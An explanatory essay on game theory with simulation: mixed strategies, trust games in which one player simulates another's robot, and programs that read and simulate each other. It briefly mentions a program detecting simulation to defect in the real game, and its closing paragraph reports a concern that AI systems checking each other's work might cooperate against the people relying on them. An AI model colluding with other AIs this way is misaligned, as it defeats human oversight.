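Rock-paper-scissors is a zero-sum game. Suppose you play rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, and your opponent can see them. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, your opponent's average payoffs are:

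- Rock: s − p
- Paper: r − s
- Scissors: p − r

These add up to zero, so unless all three are zero, at least one is positive and your opponent will choose a move that earns a positive payoff. If you play rock 40% of the time and the other moves 30% each, paper wins your opponent an average of 0.1 per round. Only playing each move a third of the time makes all three payoffs zero, and then seeing your odds doesn't help your opponent.

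John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has mixtures like this. His minimax theorem, in the form Conitzer gives, is

max over my mixtures of (min over your replies of my payoff) = min over your mixtures of (max over my replies of my payoff)

The left side is the most I can guarantee myself if you see my odds before you reply. The right side is what I get if you choose your odds as well as possible and I see them before I reply. Because the two are equal, seeing the other player's odds is worth nothing if that player has chosen them well. (This is also why Death gains nothing from knowing that the merchant's coin is fair.)

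An opponent who foresees your exact move still wins every time, however well you chose your odds.

Outside zero-sum games, visible odds can be an advantage, as they were for the leader in Conitzer's example. Conitzer also explains why the best visible mixture never does worse than a Nash equilibrium of the ordinary game, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's. The leader can always commit to its equilibrium strategy. Every reply the follower might have made in equilibrium is still a best reply, so if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor, the leader gets at least its equilibrium payoff.

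Security services use such models to plan patrols at airports and ports. An attacker who watches for long enough may learn how often guards check each gate, but not where they will be tomorrow. According to Conitzer, under a mild assumption about how the guards can be assigned, the best patrol probabilities against an attacker who has been watching are also equilibrium probabilities against one who hasn't. The defender can therefore use them without knowing whether anybody has been watching.

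The follower can lose from being able to look. In a game from *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023), Alice chooses Up or Down and Bob chooses Left or Right, with Alice's payoff first:

| | Bob chooses Left | Bob chooses Right |
|---|---|---|
| Alice chooses Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Alice chooses Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

If Alice and Bob choose at the same time, Left is always better for Bob, so Alice chooses Down and gets 2. If Alice always sees Bob's move first, Bob chooses Right, Alice's best reply is Up, and she gets only 1. If she sees Bob's probabilities instead, Bob can choose Left just under a third of the time. Alice still replies with Up, but she now averages about 0.67 while Bob averages about 2.33. So far, being able to randomize has only helped the player who can do it.

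### A game about trust

In Stackelberg games, the follower sees the leader's commitment without effort. But reading a program takes work, and the reader may decide not to do it. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* shows that the ability to randomize can then become a disadvantage.

Bob's robot asks Alice to lend it $100,000, which it can use to make a profit of $40,000. If she lends the money, the robot can either cooperate and split the profit evenly or defect and keep her money. She can also walk out. The payoffs in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first, are:

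| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Bob does best by defecting whenever Alice trusts him, so she walks out and both get nothing. Suppose Bob shows Alice the robot's code, and she can pay $2,000 to simulate it before deciding. Pure-strategy simulation would reveal the robot's action, while mixed-strategy simulation would reveal only the probability of each action.

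### If Alice can foresee the exact move

If Bob always sends a cooperative robot, Alice can save $2,000 by trusting it blindly instead of simulating it. But if she trusts blindly, Bob wants to defect, so it isn't stable for Alice always to simulate and Bob always to cooperate.

With pure-strategy simulation, both players can randomize in equilibrium. Bob gets $20,000 from a cooperative robot whether or not Alice simulates. A robot that defects gets him $100,000 if she trusts it blindly and nothing if she simulates, so he is indifferent between the two robots when she trusts blindly 20% of the time. Simulating costs Alice $2,000. She is indifferent between simulating and trusting blindly when Bob defects 2% of the time, because her expected loss from trusting a defector is then also $2,000. On average, Alice makes $17,600 and Bob makes $20,000.

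If simulation costs half as much, Alice still simulates 80% of the time, because that rate keeps Bob indifferent between cooperating and defecting, but Bob defects only half as often. Kovařík and colleagues found the same pattern in a version with a $50,000 profit and a simulation cost of $7,000. In that version, Alice simulates five times out of six and gains $16,250, while Bob defects 7% of the time and gains $25,000.

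They also prove a result about generalized trust games, where letting the simulated player commit to a move would make both players better off than in any ordinary equilibrium. Apart from some special cases with ties, if simulation is cheap enough, it creates a new equilibrium that is better for both. The equilibrium where Alice walks out still exists, so simulation makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

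All of this assumes that Alice can also foresee how the robot's random choices will turn out, which she couldn't do if the robot used a quantum coin. The 2023 paper states this assumption explicitly but leaves open how often it holds.

### How trust collapses

Suppose Alice can learn only the probability q that the robot cooperates. If she trusts it, the average payoffs before the cost of simulating are:

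- Alice: 20q − 100(1 − q) = 120q − 100
- Bob: 20q + 100(1 − q) = 100 − 80q

Each percentage point of defection costs Alice $1,200 and gains Bob $800. This is enough to undo cooperation:

1. Bob plans to send a robot that always cooperates. If Alice simulates it and trusts it, she makes $18,000 after paying for the simulation, and Bob makes $20,000.
2. Bob considers a robot that cooperates 99% of the time. Trusting it is still worth $18,800 to Alice before the cost of simulating, so she won't walk out, and Bob's average rises to $20,800.
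3. Bob can keep going. At 85%, or 102/120, Alice just recovers the $2,000, and Bob makes $32,000.
4. But when Alice decides whether to trust the robot, she has already spent the $2,000 and can't get it back. She will therefore trust any robot for which 120q is more than 100. Bob can lower q to just over 100/120, or about 83.3%, and make almost $33,300.
5. Alice can work this out before she simulates. Paying $2,000 would only tell her that she can trust the robot for an average profit of almost nothing, so she doesn't simulate.
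6. Bob now has no reason to cooperate at all, so Alice walks out and both get nothing.

Sending a mixture of robots doesn't help Bob. If some always defect and the rest cooperate just over 83.3% of the time, Alice can avoid the defectors by simulating, but she still makes almost nothing from the others.

Bob would be better off if his robot couldn't randomize. Alice would then learn its exact move, and he would make $20,000 on average, as before. He does worse with the coin because he can't resist using it and Alice knows he can't.

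The collapse happens however small the fee is. If Alice could see the odds for free, Bob could send the 83.3% robot and keep nearly all the benefit, but if she has to pay even one cent, she has no reason to look. Bob might offer to cover the fee, but *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* argues that this probably wouldn't work, because Alice could take the money and examine the robot carelessly.

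The argument depends on Alice being unable to commit in advance. If she could commit to walking out on any robot that cooperates less than 95% of the time, Bob would mostly send 95% robots, and she would make about $11,700 after costs. Without the commitment, she wouldn't carry out the threat, because once she has paid to examine an 84% robot, trusting it is still worth $800 more than walking out. Such a threat seems plausible if Alice deals with many robots and has a reputation to protect, but the model includes only one deal.

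A robot set to the exact cutoff is also unstable in the sense of Bulinski and colleagues. At 100/120, Alice is indifferent, and if she walks out, Bob loses the whole $33,300. Bob can protect himself against deliberate spite by cooperating slightly more often, but Alice may still walk out if she misjudges the odds by a percentage point or two.

### Partial trust

Alice can profit from simulation if she has a good alternative to trusting Bob fully. Suppose she can secretly register the business somewhere with higher taxes but safer banks. Alice and Bob then make only $10,000 each if the robot cooperates, but the robot can take only $25,000 if it defects.

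Alice prefers full trust to partial trust when

20q − 100(1 − q) > 10q − 25(1 − q)

which simplifies to 10q > 75(1 − q), so q has to be above 75/85, or about 88.2%. If Bob goes below this, Alice switches to partial trust and his average falls from about $29,400 to about $11,800. He therefore stops at 88.2%, where trusting the robot is worth about $5,900 to Alice. That is enough to pay for simulating it.

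In equilibrium, Bob usually sends the 88.2% robot but sometimes sends one that always defects. Alice sometimes simulates the robot and otherwise chooses partial trust without simulating. If simulating costs $2,000, Bob sends the defector 8% of the time and Alice simulates about 31% of the time. On average, she makes about $3,400 and he makes about $17,200. As the cost of simulating falls, Bob sends the defector proportionally less often.

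The safer option, partial trust, has to offer a better ratio of possible gain to possible loss than full trust. Here the ratio is 10 to 25 for partial trust and 20 to 100 for full trust. If partial trust brought Alice only $4,000 when the robot cooperated, it would be no better for her than walking out once Bob had lowered q to 83.3%, and trust would collapse as before. Bob also has to value full trust enough to keep it, rather than settle for partial trust and defect more often.

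### Coordination and privacy

Simulation can also be worthwhile if Alice has something to learn besides how trustworthy the other player is. Suppose there are two possible projects, and the players get nothing if they choose different ones. Either player can get 1 by staying out. In both projects, each player gets 20 if they cooperate, but if Alice trusts Bob and he defects, she gets −99 and he gets 40. If Alice backs out after they choose the same project, she gets 10 in one project and 9 in the other, and Bob gets −99. Without simulation, Bob would defect, so Alice would back out and leave him with −99. Both players therefore stay out.

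If Alice can simulate Bob's robot, Bob can usually send it to the project she prefers and occasionally to the other, which he likes slightly better. His robots cooperate about 91% or 92% of the time, just enough for Alice to trust them. She has a reason to simulate because she might otherwise choose the wrong project. If simulating lowers her payoff only slightly, she averages nearly 10 and Bob about 21.7. If Bob liked the projects equally, he could choose between them at random just to give her a reason to simulate.

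This equilibrium is fragile. If Bob chose his own favorite a little too often, Alice would start simulating every time. He would then always choose his favorite, she would have nothing left to learn, and both would go back to staying out.

Randomizing can also protect a secret that cooperation depends on. In an example from Kovařík and colleagues, Alice and Bob start a successful company, and Bob puts his profits in an account with a four-letter password. Alice can try to guess it, but goes to jail if she is wrong. If she could foresee Bob's exact choices, she would learn the password and take the money, so Bob would never agree to start the company. If she can learn only his probabilities, he can choose the password at random. She then knows only that all 456,976 passwords are equally likely, so she doesn't guess.

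If we add a password stage to the game with partial trust, mixed-strategy simulation can make both players better off, but pure-strategy simulation cannot. So letting Alice see more isn't always better for her or for Bob.

### When simulation cannot help

*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* also proves a negative result. Suppose Alice chooses first, and the robot sees her choice before it responds. Suppose also that the robot never chooses a response that is worse for both players than some other response. Then mixed-strategy simulation never creates an equilibrium that is better for both than the equilibria they already had.

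The proof relies on Bob being able to program the robot to respond differently to each of Alice's options. He can have it minimize her payoff from every option but one, and make that one just good enough for her to choose. This leaves Alice with only what she could have guaranteed herself anyway, so she has no reason to pay for a simulation.

The simple trust game is an example, since the robot can wait to see whether it has received the money. The result also explains why partial trust has to be secret. If the robot could tell partial trust from full trust, it could always defect under partial trust and cooperate 83.3% of the time under full trust. Alice would then lose her good alternative.

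There is probably no fast test that can tell, for every game, whether simulation helps. The same paper proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether mixed-strategy simulation adds an equilibrium that is better for both players than all the existing ones. It is also NP-hard to decide whether simulation adds one that is better for a particular player, or one with a higher total payoff. A fast method for any of these problems would also solve a large class of famously difficult problems, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

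The proof builds a game around the problem of deciding whether a network contains two groups of k points such that every point in one group is linked to every point in the other. If it does, the game already has an equilibrium that gives each player 1, and simulation can't improve on it. If it doesn't, the players get nothing without simulation, but with it Bob can get 1 and Alice can get 1 minus the cost of simulating. Deciding whether simulation helps therefore also solves the network problem.

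Kovařík and colleagues prove a similar hardness result for simulation that reveals exact moves. But if simulating reduces the simulator's payoff only slightly and the payoffs have no special structure, they can find every equilibrium in time proportional to the size of the payoff table.

### Programs that simulate each other

In these games only Alice can simulate. Suppose instead that both players submit programs that can read and run each other. The programs play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

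A program could cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but then changing a single character in one copy would make both defect. A program that runs its opponent and makes the same move would be more robust. But two such programs would run each other forever, like the predictor that tried to run a program designed to defy it.

A little randomness solves this problem. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) describes a program that Oesterheld published in 2019. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without simulating anything. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent and copies the result. If ε is 0.05 and two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations contains 20 runs on average, including the original one. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each earlier one copies that result. An opponent that always defects gets cooperation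 only 5% of the time.

With random stopping, a program can't determine how many others are waiting for its output, or whether any are. If the programs instead stopped by passing down a count of the simulations left, an opponent could use the count to detect that it was in a simulation, cooperate there, and defect in the real game.

This method doesn't carry over directly to three players. If each program runs both of the others with probability 1 − ε, each run starts 2 − 2ε new runs on average. When ε is 0.05, that average is 1.9, so the number of runs will probably keep growing forever.

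Running one opponent at random would stop the growth, but Cooper and colleagues give an example where it isn't enough. Players 2 and 3 can each either give everyone 3 or keep 8, and player 1 can fine one of them 3, which goes to the other. If all three cooperate, each gets 6. If player 2 keeps 8, it ends up below 6 only if player 1 fines it and player 3 retaliates. But if player 1 simulates player 2 and sees it defect, player 1 can't tell whether player 2 is cheating or retaliating against player 3, so it doesn't know whom to fine.

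Their solution is to give all the programs the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts immediately. Otherwise, it simulates all the programs on shorter lists, made by removing one or more numbers from the start. Every simulation has a lower count than the program that started it, so the process ends with probability 1. The programs can then sustain any average payoffs that the game allows, as long as each player gets more than the others could hold it to.

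Private randomness interferes with simulation, because a simulated program might toss its own coin and get a different result from the real one. The programs can therefore detect when another program reads its private random numbers and punish it, much as Nozick's predictor punishes people who toss coins. No method can always determine whether these numbers affect a program's choice, so the test checks only whether the program reads them.

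Without a shared list, programs that simulate each other can't reach every outcome they could reach with one, and it isn't known exactly which outcomes they can reach. Even with a shared list, the basic version has an infinite expected running time when ε is small. It always finishes, but the number of simulations grows exponentially with the count, so the rare long counts make the average infinite.

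Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, avoid endless simulation by having programs search for proofs about each other. One program cooperates only if it finds a proof, within a length limit, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two copies of this program cooperate if the limit is large enough. They also studied programs that receive only partial information about their opponents. In prisoner's dilemma experiments, more information made more cooperation possible in equilibrium, and more cooperation emerged when successful programs spread through a population. Duclaux and colleagues see a possible danger for AI safety methods in which AI systems check each other's work, because the systems might cooperate against the people relying on those checks.
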